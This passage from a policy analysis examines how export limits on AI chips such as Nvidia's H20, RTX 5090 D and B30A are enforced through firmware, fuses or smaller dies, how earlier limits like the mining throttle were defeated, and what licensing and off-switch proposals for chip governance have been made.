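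Nvidia's fix protected only new cards. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports Nvidia's statement that cards shipped from mid-May would need driver 466.27 or later. Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned an extra fuse or two so that the new chips would reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware then rejected older drivers. The faulty driver, 470.05, had a higher number than its replacement, 466.27, because the two came from different development branches. A simple version comparison would therefore have accepted the faulty driver, which is a good reason to keep a separate security version. Nvidia didn't relabel the new cards, so buyers couldn't tell which version they were getting.

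After that, miners gradually overcame the limit without Nvidia's help. NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, recovered 70% of full performance in August 2021. The following May it reached 100% on nearly all the affected cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). NiceHash could not at first unlock two models with a newer version of the limiter, but it then reached 90% on those, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reports. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* notes that the company kept its method secret, presumably to stop Nvidia from blocking it. Owners only had to run NiceHash's program, which removed the limit automatically. Others used their cards fully by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the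 same time.

In September 2022 Ethereum changed its design and stopped paying miners. The next month Nvidia removed the mining limit in driver 522.25, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) found no mention of this in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti by mining a currency closely related to Ethereum. The new driver raised the card's rate from 75 to 103 million hashes per second with no change to the hardware.

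### What carries over to export caps

The accidental driver release is the part of this history most relevant to export limits. A company that makes both capped and uncapped versions of a chip has to maintain software for both, and its engineers need builds without limits for testing. If one of those builds runs on capped cards and leaks, an attacker can use it to remove the cap, because the cards will accept its valid signature. Nvidia can reduce the risk by signing test builds with a different key that production chips reject, or by tying each build to particular chips.

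The later defeats of Lite Hash Rate are less relevant to a fixed rate cap. Lite Hash Rate had to detect Ethereum mining among a card's other workloads, and much of the contest between Nvidia and miners was over that detection. Rewriting an AI program wouldn't make the RTX 5090 D's tensor cores start operations more often. Removing the cap would require getting past the signed firmware, which is harder than fooling a detector. Nobody is publicly known to have done this on the RTX 5090 D in almost two years, whereas the mining limiter lost much of its effect within six months.

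That comparison is less reassuring because NiceHash had good reason to advertise. It wanted miners to use its software, and they could see their hash rate go up. A laboratory that removed an export cap would want to keep it quiet, since publicity could lead Nvidia to fix the flaw and BIS to stop sales of the card. It could also run the cards in a closed data centre where no outsider would measure them.

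HWCooling points out that Nvidia's opponents this time may include a state, which can use espionage or agents to obtain unrestricted software. A state or a large AI company can also pay a team of specialists for years and keep the results to itself.

How hard buyers would try to remove a cap depends on how much performance they would gain. Removing the RTX 5090 D's cap would raise its tensor speed by 41%. Across 10,000 cards, that equals about 4,100 extra cards, worth $9 million at the launch price of roughly $2,250. This is an upper estimate, because work limited by memory would hardly speed up, and some buyers could get smuggled RTX 5090s instead. The gain would be much larger for the H20 if its tensor limit is in firmware, but whether it is remains unknown. Removing such a limit from 10,000 chips would add the tensor speed of nearly 30,000 more, worth about $350 million at $12,000 each.

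### Why one reversal can reach every card

Cards of the same model usually run the same firmware, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. Finding it may take a skilled team many months. Using it afterwards may take no more than a download, and the cost per card falls as the number of cards grows:

cost per card = cost of finding the flaw ÷ number of cards + cost of installing the change

Suppose the search for a flaw costs $10 million and installation costs almost nothing. The cost per card is then $10,000 for 1,000 cards and $100 for 100,000. The cost per card of repairing fuses does not fall with volume in this way. A flaw could also affect several products. If Nvidia uses the same method to limit the RTX 5090 D, its V2 successor and the RTX Pro 5500, which share a die, one discovery might unlock all three.

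A flaw in the start-up program is the worst kind, because the program is stored in read-only memory and no update can replace it. In 2018 security researchers published such a flaw in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch, and the consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. A flaw in firmware that loads later is easier to fix, but only on cards whose owners install the update.

Physical attacks on the signature check spread much more slowly than software attacks. An attacker who has to disturb the chip's power supply at the moment of the check must do so on every card, perhaps every time it starts. But a laboratory could use this attack on one card to study the protected firmware, and then find a flaw that software alone can exploit.

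Stronger signatures wouldn't prevent most of these failures, since none of them requires forging a signature. Tying authorisation to a single chip, as both the AMD and the Nvidia patents allow, would help more. Anti-rollback fuses would let Nvidia stop a known flaw from working on its next shipment, but the cards already in China would keep the flaw unless their owners chose to remove it.

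## Using a different die

A die with fewer circuits is the most secure way to limit a chip, because no flaw can add an SM that the die never had, whereas a flaw in firmware can remove the limit from every card that runs it. Vendors have had little reason to order such a die for China, because it takes much longer than fusing an existing die and because the density test is harder to pass with a small die.

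When a news report mentions a "new chip for China", the vendor may have designed a new die, which requires a tape-out. It may instead have put a smaller die that it already makes on a new card, or built a one-die version of a product that contains two. Reusing a die needs no new masks, so the product can be ready far sooner.

### What a new die involves

To design an H100 with only 20 SMs, Nvidia could reuse its existing SM design, but its engineers would have to place fewer copies, rearrange the wiring to the cache and memory, and lay out the chip again. They would then have to simulate the logic, check that signals arrive on time across the new layout, and confirm that the factory can print every shape.

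SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* describes verification and the testing of the first chips as the largest single cost of a design. The factory also needs a mask for each layer it prints, and an advanced chip has more than 60 layers. A full set of masks costs over $10 million at 7 nanometres and close to $40 million at 3 nanometres. The H100's process belongs to the 5-nanometre generation, which includes the processes TSMC calls 4-nanometre, so a set of masks for it probably costs around $20 million.

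Estimates of the total cost vary widely. ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier, cites a 2018 estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip. A later series of estimates on the website of VBsemi, a component maker, gives $449 million. SemiAnalysis considers such figures far too high, and knows of start-ups that paid $50 million to $75 million for a 7-nanometre chip, including the software. Older estimates have also fallen over time, and ALLPCB notes that the one for 16- and 14-nanometre chips dropped from about $310 million to $106 million.

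A cut-down H100 would cost less to design than a chip made from scratch, because Nvidia already has the software. In Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, software accounts for $314 million of the total, or 43%. Taking the same share off the $449 million estimate leaves about $255 million, so the plausible range is roughly $50 million to $250 million. Spread over a million chips, that is $50 to $250 each, while a product like the H20 sells for at least $12,000.

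Time is a bigger problem than money. By a common rule of thumb, each mask layer takes a day to a day and a half in the factory, so the first wafers take two to three months before packaging. If the first chips have a fault, the vendor needs some new masks and another few months. Intel's Ice Lake server chip went through six revisions and launched more than two years after the first copies powered on. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia has taken less than a year for the same step in many cases. GPUs may also be easier to verify than server processors, since they repeat the same few blocks.

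A reasonable guess is that a smaller version of an existing Nvidia GPU would take 12 to 18 months from decision to volume sales. That allows three to six months for layout and verification, about four for masks, wafers and packaging, and the rest for testing, a possible revision and the first production run.

### Do the rules change faster than that?

Export limits have mostly changed too soon for a new die to sell for long. BIS replaced its October 2022 limits after 12 months. If Nvidia had started work on a die when those limits appeared, the product would have been ready between October 2023 and April 2024, and the replacement rule would have covered it. A die started in October 2023 would have been ready between October 2024 and April 2025. If it had similar memory to the H20, it would have sold for at most six months before the letter that stopped the H20 stopped it too.

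Fusing existing dies was much quicker. On 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the new bands, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller products, the L20 and L2. Mass production was due within a month, so the H20 had up to 16 months on the market.

US policy has changed even faster since then. The government reversed the H20 ban after three months, blocked a newer chip that November and approved the H200 in December. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, never took effect. BIS published it in January 2025 and announced in May that it was rescinding it (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*).

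A dedicated die may still be worthwhile. A vendor can start designing one before a rule appears, and a product with modest performance can remain exportable through several rule changes. The L20, for instance, has about a fifth of the H20's memory bandwidth, so it was well below the bandwidth threshold in the April 2025 letter.

Fused chips can also become unsellable. The H20 ban's cost to Nvidia, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025), was more than 20 times the highest estimate above for a cut-down die. Whether the die is fused or new, most of the money at risk is in finished chips and commitments to suppliers. The extra cost of a new die comes mainly from sales lost while waiting for it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in China in the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, a year without sales would cost it almost $10 billion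 in revenue.

### The L20 and L2

Nvidia built the L20 and L2 on dies it already sold in other products. The L20 uses the die of about 609 square millimetres from the RTX 4090 gaming card. The L2 uses a die of about 295 square millimetres from the same generation, which is also in the small L4 data-centre card.

The published specifications give the L20 a speed of 239 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and the L2 193 trillion:

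L20: TPP = 239 × 8 = 1,912; performance density = 1,912 ÷ 609 = 3.1

L2: TPP = 193 × 8 = 1,544; performance density = 1,544 ÷ 295 = 5.2

The L20 and L2 both fall outside the 2023 bands. The L20's TPP is high enough for the density test to apply, but its density is just under the 3.2 threshold. The L2's density is well over that threshold, but the test doesn't apply because its TPP is below 1,600.

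A smaller die can have as much unused performance as a larger one, and the L20 and L2 are both capped in the same sense as the H20. With all 144 SMs running at the RTX 4090's clock speed, the L20's die would have a TPP of about 5,900, so the L20 has only a third of the performance its die could deliver. The L2 is closer to its die's potential but is still 20% slower than the L4.

The RTX 5080 is a better example of an existing smaller die with almost nothing switched off. Nvidia sells the standard version of this gaming card in China, with all 84 of the die's SMs enabled. Its advertised AI speed of 1,801 trillion operations per second, which assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, corresponds to a TPP of about 3,600. As a gaming card, it only needs to stay under 4,800.

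### How the density test works against small dies

The L4 needs a full licence for export to China, while the H20 did not under the same bands, even though the L4's TPP is lower (about 1,940 against 2,368). The L4's die is about a third the size of the H20's, which gives it a performance density of 6.6, above the 5.92 threshold.

The bands imply a maximum TPP for a data-centre chip of any given size that wants to avoid both the licence and the notice procedure:

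| Die area in square millimetres | TPP must be below |
|---|---|
| up to 500 | 1,600 |
| 500 to 750 | 3.2 × area |
| 750 to 1,500 | 2,400 |

All three of Nvidia's 2023 products have a TPP just under the maximum allowed for their die. The H20 is about 1% below it, the L20 2% and the L2 3.5%. A chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 needs a die larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2) to keep its performance density below 3.2.

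If Nvidia had designed a 300-square-millimetre die to match the H20's performance, with no spare SMs, its performance density would be 7.9 and it would need a full licence. The H20 needed no licence because its performance is spread over 814 square millimetres, much of it switched off. To avoid needing a licence for the smaller die, Nvidia would have to enlarge it to more than 740 square millimetres, perhaps with extra cache, though even blank silicon would count under the formula as written.

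That removes the financial case for a dedicated die. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reports an early estimate of the wafer price, which puts an H100-sized die at about $280. A 300-square-millimetre die would cost about $90, so Nvidia would save $190 per chip and recover a $100 million design cost after about half a million chips. But a die just over 740 square millimetres would save only about $30, and even a $50 million design would need more than 1.5 million sales to pay for itself.

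BIS presumably meant the density test to catch small, efficient chips that buyers could combine in large numbers, not to encourage vendors to sell chips with disabled capability. A vendor that wants a small data-centre die with no disabled capability to restore has to keep its TPP under 1,600, a third less than the H20's.

### The B30A, half of a B300

Nvidia's B300 consists of two large dies that work as one GPU. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a single-die version for China, called the B30A. Blackwood writes in *Nvidia's new B30A chip* that the B30A would have half the B300's computing power, half its memory (144 gigabytes in four stacks) and the same kind of fast chip-to-chip links.

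The B30A was never meant to fit under the published ceilings. The B300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so half of that gives:

TPP = 7,500 × 4 = 30,000

This is 12.5 times the 2,400 limit that the H20 had to meet, which matches Heim's estimate in Domino Theory that the chip would exceed the earlier controls more than 12 times over. Nvidia was hoping for special permission, and Trump had suggested that month that a Blackwell chip might be acceptable if its performance were cut by 30% to 50%.

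Nvidia hasn't disclosed whether the B30A needed a new die design, but the specifications suggest that it could have used one of the B300's two existing dies. Each die has four memory stacks and provides half of the B300's computing power. The die's connection to a second die would go unused. Nvidia would still need a new package, which Blackwood expected to be simpler and cheaper because the B300's package has to join two dies.

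The timing supports the same conclusion. Blackwood expected samples to reach Chinese customers within about a month, and several had them by early November. If Nvidia had begun a tape-out after the government let H20 sales resume in July, four months would barely have been enough for fabrication and packaging. So Nvidia either used the B300's die or had started a single-die version much earlier.

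The chip never got a licence. Business Recorder's *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) carries a report that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow the sale, and that Nvidia was modifying the design. Nvidia responded publicly that it had no share of China's data-centre market and had left that market out of its forecasts, according to ARY News' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025).

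About a month later, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that the president had instead approved the H200, an older chip with about half the B30A's TPP. The B30A would also fail the test BIS introduced in January 2026, because its TPP is about 40% over the 21,000 threshold.

### Nothing to unlock, but plenty to add up

The B30A's performance limit would have been harder to undo than that of any capped chip Nvidia has sold to Chinese data centres. Its second die would not have been in the package, so nobody could have switched it on. Likewise, if a vendor leaves circuits out of a die, a leaked key can't restore them and a laboratory can't add them to the finished chip. An outsider can also confirm the limit by opening a sample and looking at the die.

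Even this kind of die has a little headroom. The factory still switches off a few SMs to allow for faults, and some of those SMs will work. The owner may also be able to raise the clock. These gains are likely to be a few percent, or perhaps 10% to 20%, whereas unlocking an H20 might nearly quadruple its performance if its tensor limit is in firmware.

Limiting the performance of each chip doesn't stop a customer from buying more of them. Saif Khan, who worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, told Domino Theory that China could match a data centre of B300s by buying twice as many B30As. This is roughly right, because a B300 has two of the dies that the B30A has one of, and the B30A kept the links that let many chips work together. According to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, rated the B30A more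 than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip.

Chinese companies are now trying to do the same with a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500. This card has latent capability, but buyers can use it in bulk without unlocking it. The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026) reports that Weimob, a marketing-software company, plans to install about 5,000 of them. If each has a TPP just under 4,800, the cluster will have about as much arithmetic capacity as 1,500 H100s.

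BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports larger orders, at about $11,400 per card. Three million cards would have roughly the arithmetic performance of 900,000 H100s, but one source expected Nvidia to deliver 5% to 10% of them, equivalent to between 45,000 and 90,000 H100s.

Matching one H100 takes 3.3 of these cards, which cost about $38,000, compared with $25,000 to $30,000 for the H100. The buyer also needs more servers, power and network equipment. Because the cards lack fast links, they suit running models better than training them. Buyers seem to have planned for this, as *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want the cards mainly for answering users' requests.

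### Chips made only for China after January 2026

The January 2026 policy gave vendors a way to sell much faster chips to China, but it caps a model's shipments there at half of its US shipments, so a model with no US customers can't be sold in China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* also concludes that the conditions effectively rule out China-only models.

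The way the 50% limit is calculated makes it hard to get around with a token US launch. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures it in total TPP and counts US shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application. The vendor of an older chip such as the H200 therefore starts with a large allowance, while the vendor of a new chip starts with none and can ship one unit to China for every two it sells in the United States. A vendor that deliberately weakened a chip for export would need US buyers for twice as many as it hoped to sell in China.

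A newly designed die faces two further obstacles. The condition on factory capacity is hard to meet for a die made on the same TSMC lines as chips for US users. The condition that a chip was already on sale in the United States appears in the rule's summary but not in its list of certifications. It may therefore be arguable whether this condition applies to later products, but Mortlock and colleagues read it as a requirement.

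These conditions apply only to chips that need a licence. A vendor can still make a China-only product that stays below the licensing thresholds, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D V2, but sales of that product depend on the Chinese government as well as the US government. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that China stopped issuing import permits for the card on 15 May 2026, nine months after its launch.

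This risk is smaller for the RTX Pro 5500 because Nvidia also sells it elsewhere. TechRadar found it listed at $17,999. If either government stops the trade, Nvidia can offer the unsold cards to other customers, though it might struggle to sell millions of them at that price.

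## Limits that the manufacturer can lift

Most export caps leave the disabled circuits on the die. Even if customers can't remove such a cap, the manufacturer may be able to, and so may anyone who obtains the manufacturer's keys. Chipmakers have sold processors with features that the owner could pay to switch on later. Some researchers now want regulators to control AI chips in a similar way.

### How a chip checks a licence

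The vendor gives each chip a unique identity number and ships it with a feature disabled. To enable the feature, the owner sends this number to the vendor. The vendor writes a short file that names the chip and the feature, and signs it with a private key. Engineers call this file a licence, but it is unrelated to an export licence. The chip checks the signature, much as it does for firmware, and compares the identity number in the file with its own. If both checks succeed, the chip records the licence in protected memory and switches the feature on, often at the next start.

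The signature prevents owners from writing their own licences, and the identity number prevents one paid licence from unlocking every chip of the same model. The checks have to happen inside the chip because the owner controls everything outside it, including the driver.

This arrangement would suit a vendor of export chips because, if the rules changed, the vendor could sell a licensed chip at full speed in another market, which it could not do with a fused chip. However, the cap would depend on how well the vendor protects its private key.

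### Intel's two attempts

Intel tried paid activation on home computers in 2010, with the Intel Upgrade Service. For about $50, the owner of a cheap Pentium processor could buy a code and type it into an Intel program. The code switched on an extra megabyte of cache and hyper-threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once. Intel extended the service to a few more processors in 2011 and ended it the same year.

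Intel returned to the idea with its fourth generation of Xeon server processors, launched in January 2023. Intel On Demand, at first called Software Defined Silicon, mostly covered special-purpose blocks for jobs such as encryption and compression. With Intel's Linux driver, the owner loads a certificate that contains a key, and then a second file that activates the feature. The processor uses the key to check the second file, and the feature doesn't fully work until the owner turns the machine off and on again.

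Intel On Demand lasted two processor generations. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no trace of it on the newer Xeon 6. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and removed most of its support pages. According to TechRadar, the program ended because cloud companies refused to pay extra for capabilities already in their processors.

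The scheme seems to have failed commercially rather than technically. Nobody is publicly known to have forged an On Demand licence, but that is only modest evidence that the lock is secure, because few people wanted the features enough to attack it.

### The 2022 theft from Nvidia

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and, by its own account, took about a terabyte of data. One of its demands was that Nvidia remove the Lite Hash Rate limiter, which capped mining performance. The group then published some of the stolen data, including source code, employees' login details and two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software.

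Both stolen certificates had expired years earlier, but criminals still used them within days to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's, because Windows accepted some drivers with old signatures. A stolen key therefore remains dangerous until the devices that accept it are updated to reject it. Microsoft can send an update to most Windows PCs, but Nvidia can't force one onto a GPU in a closed data centre.

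The stolen certificates could not unlock a GPU, because Windows uses them to check that a driver came from Nvidia, while the GPU checks its firmware against a different key. There is no public evidence that the group obtained a firmware key. Companies usually keep such keys in dedicated devices that sign files without releasing the key, so an intruder on the office network can't simply copy them. The stolen source code may be a greater threat to export caps, since it could help an attacker find mistakes in the software that enforces them.

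In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks, including the one on Nvidia.

### What the H20 write-down suggests

Nvidia's accounts contain indirect evidence that the company itself cannot cheaply undo the H20's cap. When the US government's letter of 9 April 2025 stopped sales to China, Nvidia had a large stock of H20s. The same die at full speed sold in other countries as the H100 for about twice the price, so Nvidia had an obvious reason to restore the chips if it could do so cheaply. Instead, it recorded a $4.5 billion charge in its quarterly report for "excess inventory and purchase obligations".

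Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it could not reduce its Hopper chips any further to comply with export rules, and so was writing off "inventory that cannot be sold or repurposed". Taken literally, this means that even Nvidia could not turn a finished H20 into an H100.

Huang's claim that the H20 "cannot be sold" proved wrong within three months. In its results for the following quarter, NVIDIA (2025) reported about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had said on the May call that the H20 had no market outside China. If Huang meant only that Nvidia didn't expect to find buyers, then "cannot be repurposed" may also have meant only that conversion wasn't worthwhile.

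Accounting rules allow a company to write down a chip that is still usable. According to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report, NVIDIA compares its stock and purchase commitments with its forecasts of demand. The $4.5 billion charge also included commitments to suppliers, and the filings don't show how much of it was for finished chips.

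The charge was smaller than the $5.5 billion Nvidia had first expected because the company could reuse certain materials (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia has not identified them, but they were most likely memory and dies without blown fuses. If so, Nvidia may have been unable to reuse dies once it had set their fuses. That would fit a permanent cut in performance, but this explanation is a guess.

Nvidia could also have had commercial reasons not to lift the chips' limits. Kress said the company had almost completed its move from Hopper to the newer Blackwell generation. She also said Nvidia had been unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and she expected it to lose about $8 billion more in H20 revenue the next quarter. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, the two sums together represent 700,000 to 875,000 chips, though Nvidia had probably not built all of them. If Nvidia had restored anywhere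 near that many, they would have competed with its new products.

Converting the H20 would also have taken engineering work. Its power limit is 400 watts, while an H100 in a large server can draw 700, so the H20's boards and cooling might not have handled the extra power. Nvidia would also have had to retest every chip, because some of the disabled SMs might be faulty.

Nvidia had political reasons too for not unlocking the H20. Doing so would have shown BIS that the cap was reversible, and officials might then have treated every capped chip as if it ran at full speed. Nvidia was also pressing the US government to reopen the Chinese market, where it could sell H20s only if they stayed capped. The government granted licences in August 2025, but sales under them came to only about $60 million.

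The $650 million sale is better evidence than the write-down that Nvidia could not easily lift the limits. The buyer was outside China and the sale needed no licence, so Nvidia could legally have supplied something faster, yet it reported the chips as H20s. Removing only the limit on the tensor cores would have given them roughly 60% of an H100's TPP. If that required only a new signed firmware file, Nvidia passed up an easy way to charge more. However, the customer may have wanted the chips for generating text, where faster tensor cores add little.

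A short calculation shows how much weight all this can bear. Suppose Nvidia was certain to behave as it did if it couldn't reverse the cut, and had a 50% chance of behaving the same way if it could:

odds that the cut is irreversible = starting odds × (100% ÷ 50%)

The odds double, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 67%. If Nvidia's other reasons were strong enough to make the second figure 80%, the result would be only 56%. The write-down therefore weakly supports the view that even Nvidia cannot reverse the H20's cut. It is not evidence about other products, such as the RTX 5090 D, whose limit may work differently.

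### Proposals for adjustable caps

Some researchers think regulators could use the maker's continuing control. In 2023, BIS asked for technical proposals to support its chip rules. In January 2024, two research institutes published studies of this approach. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and RAND published a study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, including Heim.

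Both studies describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date digital licence. The CNAS study recommends starting with chips' existing security features and strengthening them over time. The RAND study also examines a limit on networking, under which a chip would exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. That would stop buyers from combining small purchases into a large training cluster. RAND was looking for features that might exempt a chip from the export rules, so that a vendor could sell a faster chip if it built in a control.

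Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a licensing scheme that needs only new firmware. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and identity number, and accepts the licence only if its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used. The chip then counts down the allowance as it works and halts at zero unless it has another licence.

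Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At the H100's top clock speed, that lasts just under six days:

10^15 cycles ÷ 1.98 billion cycles per second = about 505,000 seconds

The chip needs a record of used licences that its owner can't erase. Fuses are an obvious place for it, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. If each licence lasts six days and uses up one bit, 100 bits would last about 20 months. To last five years, each licence would have to cover 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it, so that nobody could reuse an old reply.

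Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 already has most of the necessary security features. A working prototype might take three months and a sturdier version six. Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because it doesn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. But owners of chips already sold would have to install it, and Petrie suggested making installation a condition of buying more chips.

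Petrie's design is an on-off switch rather than a performance cap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a closer match for export rules, a chip that drops to a reduced capacity when its licence runs out. A vendor could set that capacity just under a TPP of 2,400 and let a licence raise it. This would probably gain the vendor nothing under the present rules, because BIS goes by the highest performance the manufacturer claims. BIS or Congress would first have to create an exemption.

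A cap of this kind could also combine a licence with a fixed maximum. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a design in which a limit in the silicon sets the most that any licence can allow. On an export chip, fuses might set a ceiling of 9,000 TPP, while licences moved the working limit between 2,400 and 9,000. Someone who stole the signing key could then unlock no more than 9,000 TPP.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

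In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed spreading the lock across the whole die, because firmware can be a single point of failure. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a minor but essential operation, such as part of an addition or the routing of data. Each block would generate its own random number, wait for a licence that matched it, and stop its operation when the licence's allowance ran out. If some of these operations stopped, the chip would produce wrong results.

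Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker with a focused ion beam would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If this took 1,000 edits and each had a 99% chance of success, about one chip in 23,000 would survive.

None of this helps if someone steals the signing key, since every block would accept licences the thief signed. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. The authority would also need to keep backups of the key in several places, because if an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips would permanently stop working once their allowances ran out.

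Hardware locks are also slow to take effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that new hardware takes years to design and make, and even longer to replace the chips already in use. Petrie's 2024 paper gives two to four years for a hardware version and about one year for firmware.

### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or shutdown technology.

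Nvidia denied it, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, followed with a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that owners couldn't control and hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993, with a built-in way for officials to decrypt messages. Researchers found weaknesses in it and the project failed. Reber accepted software that helps owners find or monitor their own equipment, as long as they choose to use it.

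Nvidia may be able to change a performance cap even if, as it says, its chips have no kill switch. A kill switch would act on a chip without the owner's consent, whereas new firmware has no effect until the owner installs it. The H20 could lack any remote control and still run faster if Nvidia signed different firmware for it and the owner installed it.

Offline licensing needs no hidden connection either, because the owner can carry the licence on a storage device to a machine with no internet connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner can block any signal that tells it to stop. Whoever signs the licences can still stop the chip by refusing to sign the next one, so a Chinese buyer would have good reason to call this a kill switch.

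A chip that falls back to a lower speed is easier to justify, because the buyer always keeps the performance that the export rules originally allowed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar suggestion, a basic set of actions that never need a licence. Enforcement would be weaker, though, because a smuggled chip would keep working at its lower speed.

Beijing might still object to a chip with an openly built-in licence check. In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying H20s, which helps to explain why Nvidia's licensed sales were so small. Fear of a hidden switch and a preference for domestic chips may both have contributed to that decision. A disclosed check would give Chinese officials a much stronger argument than they had against the H20.

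Reber's security objection applies more strongly to a single master key than to the newer designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats forged licences as a main risk and calls for careful management of keys. If two thirds of a group of regulators have to sign, as Petrie suggested in 2024, a thief would have to steal keys from several of them. Petrie's later design stores only a public key in most blocks, so taking a chip apart reveals nothing that could be used to sign a licence. These measures reduce the danger but do not remove it, because a mistake in the licence-checking circuit would be present in every chip.

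Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, doubts that such a mechanism would withstand attack by a state. Rohlf compares it to the copy protection on films and games, which also has to work on a device held by the person it restricts. A state can buy many chips to practise on and try to steal the source code. Apple's iPhones have resisted attack fairly well, but Rohlf expects an adversary to spend far more on defeating an export control than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

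Petrie answers that the lock only has to prevent large-scale use. Rohlf accepts the same standard and asks that the cost of an attack rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Firmware licensing fails this test if one software flaw unlocks every chip, while thousands of separate hardware blocks are more likely to pass.

Rohlf also points out that the mechanism is useless unless every sufficiently fast chip has it, since buyers will choose chips without it. This is a serious problem for any licensing scheme that starts now, because millions of accelerators without such a lock are already in use and Chinese companies make their own.

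### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring something more modest. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters check where advanced AI chips are after they leave the United States. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. These methods are meant to find smuggled chips and would not change a chip's speed.

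The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for proving a chip's identity and location. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and provides records for BIS audits. The requirement goes beyond the optional monitoring that Reber defended 16 months earlier, though the announced purpose is to report on chips, not to control them.

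The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott's approval was the last the bills needed to join the package. Congressional leaders expected to release the package within days. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

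## How to test whether a chip is within its limit

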